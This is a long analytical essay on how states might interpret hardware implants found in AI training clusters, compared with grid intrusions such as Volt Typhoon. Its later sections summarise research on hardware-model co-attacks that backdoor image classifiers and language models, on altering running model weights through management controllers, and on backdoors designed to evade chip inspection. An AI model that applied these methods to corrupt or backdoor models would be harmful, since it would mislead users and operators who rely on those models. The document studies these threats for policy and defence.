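# Why hardware implants in AI clusters are read differently from grid malware

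## What the two kinds of hidden access are, and what a victim must decide

States routinely break into each other's computers and often leave a way to get back in. A government that finds such hidden access must decide what it was for before deciding how to respond. When the access is in an electricity grid, Western governments have come to interpret it as preparation for disruption in a war. Hidden access can also exist in the computers companies use to build artificial intelligence, where it may take the form of a tampered hardware component. Governments have no settled way of interpreting such a discovery.

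In a hypothetical country, engineers at a regional power company notice that somebody has been logging in to the control network with a contractor's password. The intruder has installed no malware and changed no settings. Over the two years covered by the logs, the intruder has copied some substation diagrams and returned every few weeks, apparently to check that the password still works. In the same country, technicians at an AI company are replacing failed server boards when one of them spots a component that isn't in the manufacturer's drawings. Nobody can say what it does. The boards passed through four firms in three countries on their way to the data centre, and the company is using several hundred more from the same batch to develop its next model.

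The government will probably reach a view on the power company intrusion within days, because substation diagrams are of little use to a foreign state that never means to switch a substation off. The purpose of the AI company's component is harder to judge. Theft comes to mind first because the company owns secrets worth stealing, but a rival might also want to slow the company's machines, and a part that can copy data may be able to corrupt it too.

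### The layers of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is made up of thousands of AI chips working on one job, linked by fast networks within one data centre or across several. Clusters for the most advanced models run to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the parts. The chips are mostly graphics processors or similar designs, and fast memory beside them holds the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The chips sit on boards alongside ordinary processors, network adapters and storage controllers. Each board also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely check temperatures, update built-in software or restart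 the machine. Networks connect the chips within and between racks, and power and cooling systems keep the cluster running.

What an implant could do depends on where it sits. According to Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a tampered processor could in principle corrupt a model, extract information, or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. A very small disturbance can be enough to corrupt a model. *AI’s hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) recounts an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a graphics processor's memory. An extra part on a board might observe data passing between components, or make the board fail. A management controller gives an intruder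 more control, because it can change how a machine starts and cut its power. Tampered network equipment could copy or delay traffic, and since chips on a shared job must keep exchanging results, one slow link can hold back the rest. Stealing a whole model is harder, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and IAPS points out that files of this size are hard to move out unnoticed.

Power and cooling equipment is different because it mostly offers an intruder little to learn and a lot to break, although measurements of power draw can leak some secrets. IAPS lists it, along with cables, among the things an attacker might tamper with before installation. Guo and Tomlinson leave it to separate work, noting only that attacks on it can put a data centre out of service. A government would probably interpret an intruder there much as it would the one in the power company. Closer to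 the chips, one foothold may give access to both the secrets and the cluster's work, which makes the intrusion harder to interpret.

It also matters whether the cluster is used for training, which produces an AI model, or inference, which runs the finished model for users. A large training run takes weeks or months, and one failed machine can halt the whole run. Inference consists of many small requests, so users notice trouble there almost at once. Damage to training shows up later, as a delay or a model that is worse than it should have been, and it has many innocent explanations. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Defective chips that pass factory testing can also return wrong arithmetic results without raising an error. Many data centres do both kinds of work, so finding a strange part in one does not by itself show that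 someone was targeting training.

### Hardware implants, firmware and software access

A hardware implant is a hidden change to a chip, board or other component, or to the firmware it ships with, that serves someone other than the owner. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to the silicon itself, which no later update can remove. Most firms that design chips send the design to another company's factory, which creates an opportunity to alter it. Other implants are much cruder. In November 2026 Trezor, which makes devices for safeguarding cryptocurrency, confirmed that three of its devices from one reseller contained an extra circuit board able to copy the owner's recovery phrase (The Hacker News, 2026). That case points to ordinary theft and has nothing to do with AI, but it shows that implants can turn up in products people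 buy and trust.

Prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to a rival's system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. In power grids and similar utilities, this access can be malicious software or just a working password. "Grid malware" is shorthand for all such access, even when it involves no malware.

Firmware lies between hardware implants and software access. It is software, but it sits inside a component and runs beneath the operating system. Malicious firmware can therefore survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, as Guo and Tomlinson note. Someone at a supplier can alter firmware before delivery, and an intruder on another continent can alter it years later if the component has a weakness. Researchers keep finding such weaknesses. In August 2026 the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen new ones in management controllers from makers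 including Dell, Lenovo and Huawei, and its scans found about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

Tampered firmware counts as a hardware implant if it arrived with the component, and as software access if somebody installed it later. The code could be identical in both cases, so a victim who has only the code may not know whether to investigate its suppliers or its own network.

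### Four readings of a discovery

The victim's judgement of what an intrusion was for is its reading of that intrusion. Four readings matter here.

Espionage is the covert collection of information, and it leaves the target working as before. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, based on Edward Snowden's disclosures, that the United States has run extensive programmes to put spying implants in technology bound for other countries.

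Wartime preparation is access that an intruder keeps for use if a war or crisis comes. The usual example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that American agencies found in the networks of US utilities.

A preventive attack does harm now to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. One example is Stuxnet, the malicious code that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

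A held threat is a means of sabotage that its owner keeps available but unused to influence a rival. For instance, a government might privately tell a rival that it can stop the rival's largest training run, and will if the run passes a certain size.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a system or its output, often disguised as a fault. A preventive attack carries it out, while wartime preparation and a held threat keep it in reserve. The latter two may involve the same access, but they differ in what the intruder wants the victim to know. Access meant for a war is most useful while it stays secret, whereas a threat has no effect on a rival who is unaware of it. Discovery can therefore ruin a war plan but leave a threat effective, provided the victim suspects there are more implants it has not found.

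Strategists distinguish between "preventive" and "pre-emptive" strikes, although the two words are close to synonyms in ordinary speech. The Royal Australian Air Force defines a preventive strike as one that keeps an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack, and a pre-emptive strike as one that responds to an obvious threat of attack. Sabotaging a training run that would produce a powerful military model next year would be preventive, while disabling computers that were about to guide a missile salvo would be pre-emptive. Any AI on those computers would be doing inference. Damage to training will rarely be pre-emptive, because it harms a capability that the rival does not yet have.

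### How a victim gets from evidence to a reading

A victim who finds hidden access has to infer its purpose, and the physical evidence often doesn't settle the question. Soldiers and spies usually carry different equipment, but hackers can use the same tools to get in whether they want to steal or destroy. In a 2009 study of American cyberattack policy, the US National Academies wrote that the technical difference lies in the payload, meaning what the code does once it is inside. The target may therefore be unable to tell spying from attack, and may decide wrongly. The National Academies also observed that attacks often need a good deal of intelligence first, which the attacker gathers by the methods of espionage. Somebody caught copying diagrams could be a spy, or a saboteur preparing an attack.

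Officials have to judge the purpose of the access from its target, its function and the circumstances. Function helps most when it is narrow. Espionage by computer normally uses the smallest intervention that still gets the information out, according to Lin, who has directed cyber policy studies for the National Research Council. By that standard, a part that can only copy and transmit data fits espionage well, while one that alters calculations is suspicious. But tampering can also serve eavesdropping, as in the National Academies' example of a processor whose designers have secretly made its encryption useless. And many discoveries will resemble a hijacked management controller, which can do so many things that officials can infer little about its purpose from its function. The victim then has to rely on what the cluster was working on, whether the two states were close to a crisis, and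 whether the rival had objected to the work beforehand.

Even proof that an implant interferes with training would leave the attacker's purpose unclear. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. In their hypothetical example, Chinese operatives corrupt an American coding model so that it writes software with exploitable flaws, then use those flaws to get into infrastructure. An attacker with that plan wants the training run to succeed and the model to be widely used. The purpose would be espionage or preparation for war, and a government that saw it as an attempt to hold back American AI would be mistaken. Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker is more likely to do this by poisoning training data than by tampering with hardware, but an implant would create the same ambiguity.

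Discovering hidden access can also cause damage that the intruder never intended. The AI company in the invented case has one strange part and several hundred suspect boards, and it may well stop training while it checks them. If the part turns out to be a listening device, the company will still have lost weeks. The National Academies define a cyberattack as something that seeks to make systems "unavailable or untrustworthy". Officials who add up the lost time may be inclined to call the operation an attack, even if the intruder meant only to listen.

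### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state implant aimed at AI training, or of any state hardware implant in an AI cluster. The recent news is about demonstrations. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October the security firm Eclypsium described how tampering with the firmware and software beneath a model could change its behaviour. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Nvidia, the chipmaker whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks this route. The tests used finished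 models, so they bear on inference more than on training. A month later, Osborne warned that AI hardware goes largely unchecked, citing laboratory work, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips.

The best-known allegation about servers in general dates from 2018, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on Supermicro boards. Fortune (2018) summarized the supposed targets as sensitive government networks and corporate secrets, so even this allegation was of espionage. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* reports that security agencies in the United States and Europe said they could find no evidence for it.

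The lack of public cases has several possible causes, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell them apart. Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from an Indian policy institute, notes a "striking lack" of confirmed cases of any sort and attributes it partly to how hard a good backdoor is to detect. People who do find one may keep quiet. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, calls the hardware community much more tight-lipped than the software community. IAPS found that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged the attacker to be acting alone. States may also not have had enough reason to try. Banerjee and Aarne considered sabotage of AI unlikely at the capability levels they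 saw, but expected it to become plausible once AI is central to weapons.

Any claim about how a government would interpret such an implant therefore has to be conditional. Grid intrusions, the sabotage of nuclear programmes and disputes over chips can indicate which features of a discovery push a victim towards one interpretation or another, but not how often a government would reach that interpretation or how sure of it officials would be. Officials who learn of a new grid intrusion can compare it with earlier ones, but the first government to find an implant in a training cluster will have no such precedent and will probably rely more on what it already believes about the rival.

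## How grid malware came to be read as preparation for war

When American officials began to uncover a Russian group inside power companies around the end of 2012, they assumed it was only spying, not preparing for war. Security researchers call the group Energetic Bear or Dragonfly. The officials gave up that view in 2014, when the group tampered with software updates that reached hundreds of systems with access to power switches. Two former officials described the change in a New York Times article, *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (2019), which the human rights group Equipo Nizkor reprinted.

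On 23 December 2015 attackers used such access to cause a blackout in Ukraine. They opened the breakers at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers of three power companies lost electricity for several hours. The attackers probably first got in through deceptive emails, as early as May 2014, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial equipment. They may have had access for a year and a half before they did any visible harm. In 2016 a second attack used code tailored to Ukraine's control systems. As of 2020 these were the only two cyberattacks publicly known to have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking might worsen a crisis between the United States and China.

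American experts who went to Ukraine after the 2015 attack concluded that one of the Russian intelligence units involved had also made significant inroads into the US grid. After that, officials who found Russian hackers in an American utility had to treat a blackout as a real possibility.

Cutting the power has an obvious use in a war, because most American military bases depend on the same utilities as the towns around them. It would also leave homes and hospitals without power, and under UN norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure. An ordinary spy would find little to steal from a grid. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* treats industrial control systems as more likely targets for attack preparation than for intelligence gathering, though with exceptions.

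### Volt Typhoon

Microsoft disclosed Volt Typhoon in May 2023, after the group had been active in Guam and on the US mainland for about two years. The company had only medium confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026).

Brennan, Falsone and Lemieux (2023), in *Securing U.S. Infrastructure Amid Volt Typhoon Threat*, saw little doubt that Volt Typhoon's access to infrastructure in Guam was war planning. They counted at least eight earlier Chinese campaigns since 2014, all for surveillance, spying or the theft of intellectual property, so most people would have expected espionage again. They thought this one was different largely because it reached Guam, which is the westernmost place from which the United States can project power and would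 be central to any American response to an invasion of Taiwan.

In February 2024 the US government published a much firmer judgement in a joint advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The cyber defence agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued it with agencies in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. The US agencies had confirmed intrusions in several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small firms with weak security that provided critical services to larger organisations or important places. In some networks the intruders had kept their access for at least five years.

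The agencies found that Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once it was inside a network, although newspapers wrote of hidden code. The intruders usually got in through a weakness in a router, firewall or similar device, stole an administrator's password, and then logged in as that administrator. They worked with tools that were already on the machines, a technique called "living off the land". In some instances they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, when a login would look odd.

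### The advisory's inference

The agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. They reached this conclusion by combining several observations, each of which supports a different part of it.

The choice of targets was evidence against espionage, because a small water utility has few secrets. That evidence is weak by itself, since a foreign government might have many reasons to want to know how a rival's infrastructure works.

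The intruders' behaviour made espionage look even less likely. Once they had working passwords, they explored the network and then did very little. Security companies reported the same pattern and saw no theft of data beyond the passwords. But the intruders kept returning, often over several years, to make sure they could still get in. At one organisation they probably copied the database of every user's scrambled password from three servers over four years. At another they copied the password database twice in nine months. Because they went to this trouble and took almost nothing else, they seem to have wanted the access itself.

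The agencies inferred what the intruders meant to do with their access from the systems they were trying to reach. Most of the intrusions were in office networks, but the intruders looked for routes into operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumping water or switching power. The most obvious use for access to that equipment is disruption. The intruders tried the default passwords that manufacturers set on it. In some cases they could have reached it, and in one confirmed case they had already moved to a control system and could have gone on to another.

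Nothing in the networks showed that the disruption was meant for a war. The agencies judged with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt physical systems, but wrote that they were "concerned about the potential" for disruption in a conflict. The link to war was an inference. China had the means to cause disruption and wasn't using it, so it was presumably waiting for something, most obviously a conflict over Taiwan.

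American officials read some long-term Chinese intrusions into important networks as espionage rather than preparation for war. In August 2025 CISA and its partners said that another Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure around the world was meant to feed a global espionage system. American officials also treated Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, as espionage of the kind the United States itself conducts, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. Salt Typhoon's hackers had collected senior officials' calls and text messages. Long-term access to an important sector is therefore not enough for an intrusion to be read as preparation for war. That reading also seems to require that the victim can't think of much worth stealing.

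### Slowing the military or disrupting civilian life

Even officials who thought the access was meant for a conflict disagreed about how China would use it. In July 2023 the New York Times reported (in a story carried by the Star Tribune) that the Biden administration was debating whether the main aim was to disrupt the military or civilian life more broadly. Nobody in the government disputed that China was responsible.

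The military explanation was that cutting power, water and communications to bases could slow American deployments. Even a delay of a few days or weeks might help China take Taiwan before US forces arrived. Intelligence agencies had also assessed that Chinese officials might expect civilian outages in the United States to leave Americans too preoccupied to think much about a war overseas.

Officials started their search in areas with many military bases, so they would have found more intrusions near bases even if the hackers had spread evenly across the country. This makes the location of the early discoveries weaker evidence for the military explanation than it seemed. It was also unclear whether the plan would work. Officials thought that in many cases power and communications could return within days, and that China might not know how much delay it could cause.

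One of Biden's most senior advisers raised the further possibility that the intrusions were "signaling". The White House nonetheless decided to remove the intruders rather than leave them in place and watch them. Brennan and colleagues thought defenders should assume that China had several aims at once, including continued intelligence gathering. That is sensible advice for a utility, since the same blackout can stop a port and darken a suburb, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide what message, if any, the other side is sending.

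### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China has consistently denied responsibility in public. Its embassy in Washington did so in 2023, and a spokesman added that most of the cyberattacks on Chinese government departments came from the United States, according to Digital Watch's *US hunts for Chinese malware that could disrupt military operations*. In an April 2024 report, a Chinese government computer-virus centre and the security company 360 blamed a criminal ransomware gang called "Dark Power". A Foreign Ministry spokesman endorsed that account, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* (2024).

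American officials say they heard something different in private, at a half-day meeting with Chinese officials in Geneva in December 2024, which the Wall Street Journal reported the following April. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. Neither Wang nor any colleague directly said that China was responsible, according to a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. A former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The headline of Schneier (2025), *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, is more accurate than those that simply announced an admission.

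China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the report "complete disinformation" and, in the same statement, complained of American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and of military cyber cooperation between the United States and Taiwan. If Wang raised Volt Typhoon and Taiwan together in Geneva as separate grievances, the Americans could have inferred a link that he didn't intend. But the Americans were at the meeting, and the Chinese government had strong reason to deny the report.

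If the Americans understood Wang correctly, the access had become partly a threat to hold over the United States. China probably hadn't planned it that way, since the intruders had spent years trying not to be noticed. The Geneva meeting came nineteen months after Microsoft's disclosure, and China may have found a use for access that the United States already knew about.

### American code in Russia's grid

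The United States has reportedly done much the same to Russia. According to the 2019 article that Equipo Nizkor reprinted, American agencies had kept reconnaissance tools in the Russian grid's control systems since at least 2012 and later added potentially crippling malware under the Trump administration. There was no evidence that they had used it to cut power. An earlier American plan, Nitro Zeus, would have cut off Iran's electricity if the two countries had gone to war.

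Some officials told the Times that the code in Russia was a signal to Moscow, and others said it would let the United States respond if President Putin became more aggressive. There are reasons to believe it was a signal. The National Security Council told the newspaper it had no security concerns about the story, so someone may have wanted Russia to read it. That same week John Bolton, the national security adviser, spoke publicly of telling Russia and others "You will pay a price" for their cyber operations. Chesney (2019), in *U.S. Cyber Command and the Russian Grid*, also saw the operation as a response to years of Russian efforts to gain similar access to American energy systems.

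But it would have been a strange warning. Two officials believed that President Trump had not received a detailed briefing on the code, and Trump then called the newspaper's decision to publish treasonous. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, pointed out that nobody had stated what Russia should do to get the code removed, and a threat without a demand gives its target little reason to change course. *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion* (Jensen, 2019) added that getting into a grid demonstrates ability but not resolve, and Russia had good reason to doubt that Washington would black out a nuclear-armed country.

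Jensen also worried that the United States had given up useful access to send the message. But Lin (2019), in *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid*, argued that officials probably had other ways into the grid, because they would have been foolish to let the story run if they had only one. If Lin is right, a state can reveal some of its access as a warning and keep the rest for a war.

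The most likely explanation is that some American officials wanted to send a warning, others wanted a wartime option, and the same code served both purposes. A Russian investigator who found the code could hardly have worked out a single purpose, because those officials didn't share one.

### How well the inference holds up

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* points out that hackers can move from spying to preparing an attack without leaving a trace, so even a correct judgement of what they are doing can go out of date. Some evidence suggests that the 2015 operation in Ukraine began as espionage and only later became an attack. A defender who found the hackers early might have been right to call them spies and still have lost power that December.

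Most grid access that has come to light has never been used to cause a blackout. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Volt Typhoon has cut off anyone's electricity or water. These years of inactivity are less reassuring than they sound, because hackers preparing for a war would do nothing until it began. But they are also poor evidence for the official reading that the hackers are preparing for one, because hackers would be just as inactive if their government wanted a bargaining chip or if they had lost interest.

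The group's later activity has been more informative. The industrial security company Dragos found that Volt Typhoon remained active in US utilities through 2025, and Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, said that some compromised sites would never be found, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Dragos also saw the hackers interacting directly with devices connected to control networks and stealing sensor and operational data, which strengthens the case that they want to be able to disrupt physical systems. The advisory's observation that the hackers were not stealing data no longer holds. The overall conclusion still does, but now mainly because the stolen data would help someone plan an attack on a utility.

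The list of victims has become more mixed too. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon had hidden its operations since late 2023 behind chains of hijacked routers and other devices, each of which it could rebuild in under two minutes. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims, as Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. These included energy and water organisations, but also government bodies, defence contractors and universities, which hold plenty of information worth stealing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cited sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities had also been affected. With targets this varied, the group may well be both spying and preparing for war.

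Official and expert descriptions have begun to reflect this. In April 2026, CISA and its foreign partners warned that groups including Volt Typhoon used networks of hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). In September, Ferren, Segal and Doshi wrote in *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, that China's goal was "not simply espionage". They thought it wanted leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a conflict. Wartime preparation is still the main reading, but fewer people now present it as the only one.

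It is uncertain whether any state has recently used grid access in a military operation. On 3 January 2026 much of Caracas lost power as US forces came to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump credited "a certain expertise", which Axios (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026) and others took to mean hacking. Officials briefed on the raid later told the New York Times that cyberattacks had caused outages, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* points to videos and photographs of serious physical damage at three or more substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says little is known about whether US Cyber Command supplied reconnaissance, disruption or both. If the officials are right,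 the United States has used access to a grid for the same purpose it attributes to Volt Typhoon, which is to cut power in support of a military operation.

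## How long each lasts and when it is found

Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for at least five years, but a utility that finds an intruder like this can usually remove it without replacing much equipment. The utility changes the password of every account the intruder might have used, deletes any accounts the intruder created, and repairs or replaces the router or firewall that let the intruder in. The work is tedious, and the intruder may still get back in through an account the utility missed or find another way in.

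Firmware is harder to clean, because reinstalling the operating system doesn't change it. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security firm, found that an attacker could put malicious code in a server's management controller and that the code would still be there for the next customer. NVIDIA's security team found 18 weaknesses in one firmware package that many data centres use for these controllers. An owner can overwrite bad firmware with a clean copy, unless the malicious code also controls the update process. In that case, technicians have to rewrite the memory chip directly or throw the board away.

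A change to the silicon may last as long as the chip, as Dorschel and colleagues point out, so the owner has to replace the chip to remove it. The best AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a replacement from the same factory may contain the same change.

Long-lasting access to a grid tells a victim more about an intruder's current aims than an old hardware implant does. Passwords expire and companies replace routers, so an intruder who still has access to a grid after several years has probably worked to keep it. Volt Typhoon's repeated visits were part of the evidence that it wanted the access for its own sake. An implant needs no such upkeep, so technicians who find one in a three-year-old chip learn that somebody wanted it there three years ago, but very little about what that person or group wants now.

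An implant may also stop being useful sooner than its permanence suggests. Companies replace AI chips after a few years, whereas substations run for decades. A military planner who doesn't know when a war will come would have to get a new implant into each generation of chips. This is a modest reason to doubt that an implant in an AI cluster is preparation for war, although it might not matter to a planner who expected a war soon.

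### Whether the intruder can take it back

A government that wants to calm a dispute might do so by giving up hidden access. Access to a grid is easy to give up because the intruders can remotely delete their tools and stop logging in. Convincing the victim that they have done so is much harder, because a victim who sees fewer suspicious logins may conclude that the intruders have learned to hide better. The intruders' government could hand over a list of the accounts it controls, but the victim could not tell whether the list was complete. China would also have to admit openly to intrusions that it denies in public.

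A government can't retrieve an implant from a rival's data centre. It may be able to switch some implants off remotely, and malicious firmware might be able to erase itself. With altered silicon, the only real concession is to tell the rival which parts to remove. The intruder would lose more by doing this than by abandoning a password, since it would probably expose the supplier or courier who made the tampering possible. The rival could also open the parts and check. Disclosure might therefore be more convincing than a promise to leave a grid alone, at least for the parts disclosed.

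*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), a study of tampered AI chips, describes circuits that could stay inactive through all testing and activate only after months of use. If a government planted such a device during a dispute, the device could activate after the dispute had ended and the government no longer wanted it to, with no way to stop it except to confess.

### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

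An implant can last for years without being a weapon. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence used bugs in sixteen IBM electric typewriters to read what American diplomats typed at the embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's history of the affair, the Soviets hid each bug inside a metal bar, where it sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and transmitted them by radio. Routine inspections missed the bugs for years. After a tip from an allied government, the NSA launched Project GUNMAN and shipped roughly eleven tons of embassy equipment back to the United States for examination. A technician spotted the first bug in an X-ray image in July 1984.

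The bugs were hardware implants that lasted for years, and the only sure remedy was to replace the machines. They were plainly for espionage. Spies and saboteurs want implants to last for the same reasons, so durability alone shouldn't change whether officials read an implant as espionage or sabotage.

The typewriter case suggests a better test, which is to ask how information would get out. Typed text is so compact that a short radio signal could carry pages of it. An AI model is far too large for that, although a spy might settle for passwords or a few design secrets. If an implant has no means of sending anything, directly or through the cluster's network, espionage is an implausible purpose. But investigators who find no such means may have missed it, since the embassy's inspectors had found nothing either.

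### What inspectors can find in a chip

The NSA's technicians could X-ray a typewriter and compare it with a clean one, but comparing a modern chip with its design is much harder. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well it can work. One of the researchers had designed four chips and had them manufactured, with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The team couldn't tamper with the finished chips, so this researcher altered the design files instead, so that the chips no longer matched them. Colleagues then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They ground and etched the chips down to the lowest layers, took thousands of electron microscope images, and used software to compare every standard cell, a small ready-made block of logic, with the altered files.

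Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports that the team found 37 of 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells out of more than 1.5 million. The researchers rightly call that a very good rate, but it means more than a dozen false alarms for every real change. On a chip with a billion cells, the same rate would produce over 300,000 false alarms. The leading AI chips have much smaller features than any chip the team examined, and some have more than a hundred billion transistors.

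Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem, and developed a comparison method that missed none of the 40 changes. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. These pairs were most common at 28 nanometres. By swapping such cells, the researchers designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor that this kind of inspection would not have caught. They concluded that the problem lies mostly in the cells, not in the image quality. A designer can avoid these pairs with little downside, and more elaborate imaging or electrical tests might tell some of them apart, although the researchers didn't try these.

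Inspection at this level destroys the chip, so a company can examine only a sample. If somebody altered the design before manufacture, every chip has the change and examining one is enough. If somebody tampered with only ten chips in a batch of a thousand, inspectors who destroy ten at random have about one chance in ten of including a bad one. Inspectors also need a copy of the design that they trust, to compare with the chip. If they find a difference, they may be able to tell what the altered circuit does, but not why somebody wanted it.

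### Experiments with tampered AI hardware

Several groups have shown that tampered hardware can make an AI system misbehave. *HAMLOCK*, by Amgain and colleagues, describes an attack split between a model and the chip that runs it. The altered model behaves normally on clean hardware, so testing it there doesn't reveal the attack. On the tampered chip, image classifiers mislabelled pictures containing a chosen mark, and did so every time on several standard image collections. The extra circuitry could add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. The researchers argued that tests on the chip itself would be impractical, but they didn't run any.

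Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to three language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*. Their attack made a model refuse selected requests with a success rate of up to 99.9%, and automated checks of the chip design did not detect the tampering. Both studies assume a supplier who handles both the model and the chip. Both also cover specialised chips for small devices, and *HAMLOCK* explicitly excludes the general-purpose graphics processors used in most AI clusters.

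*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a slower kind of damage. Heidary and Joardar simulated a chip that a dishonest factory had rewired so that some of its transistors would wear out early. The chip calculates correctly when new and passes the buyer's tests. After four years of simulated use, accuracy had fallen by up to 64%, and by an average of 14% for transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. This attack would be of little use to a rival who wanted to spoil one training run quickly. Heidary and Joardar also mention an attacker who wants to damage the manufacturer's reputation. Officials thinking about spies and wars could easily overlook this commercial motive.

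Eclypsium's October 2026 demonstration was closer to the equipment in a real data centre. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Nvidia as a partner in the work. The researchers changed models that were already running, and the attack took less than a minute, as 何 reports. Companies often check that a model is genuine when they load it. Somebody with enough control of the hardware can alter the model after that check, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Geller quotes a warning in the report that a small change could lead a model to write code with a particular security flaw, which is a subtler effect than bad medical advice.

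According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's report, the attacker first needed access to the management controller or to a data processing unit, which handles network traffic and can read the machine's memory. Certain protections also had to be off, which fits Nvidia's reply that strong memory protection blocks the attack. Two outside experts whom CNN consulted nevertheless found the results credible, and Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA. The disagreement is mostly about how many data centres have the protections switched on, which the demonstration can't establish.

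All of these experiments damaged finished models, so they are evidence about inference. The argument that an implant could also spoil training rests mainly on the access it would give an intruder. Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, has written that a backdoor in the management controllers of Nvidia's DGX servers could control the training datasets as well as the models. That is plausible given how much these controllers can do, but being able to reach the data does not show that an intruder could spoil a training run unnoticed.

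### Why sabotage can pass for ordinary failure

Sabotage of AI training would be hard to notice among the many ordinary failures. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 models on a cluster of about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. It attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. These figures are dated, and today's largest clusters have many times more chips.

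If an implant had raised Meta's 419 interruptions by 10%, there would have been 42 more in the same 54 days. If interruptions occur independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of 419, or about 20. An increase of 42 is roughly two standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about once in fifty such runs. An engineer might well investigate, but the increase would not be enough evidence to accuse a foreign government.

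Even this assumes that Meta knew the normal rate exactly. If it had only one earlier run of the same length to compare against, chance would have affected both counts, and the excess would shrink to about 1.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about 8% of the time. Interruptions also come in clusters, because one bad switch or hot afternoon can cause several, which makes a small increase even harder to detect.

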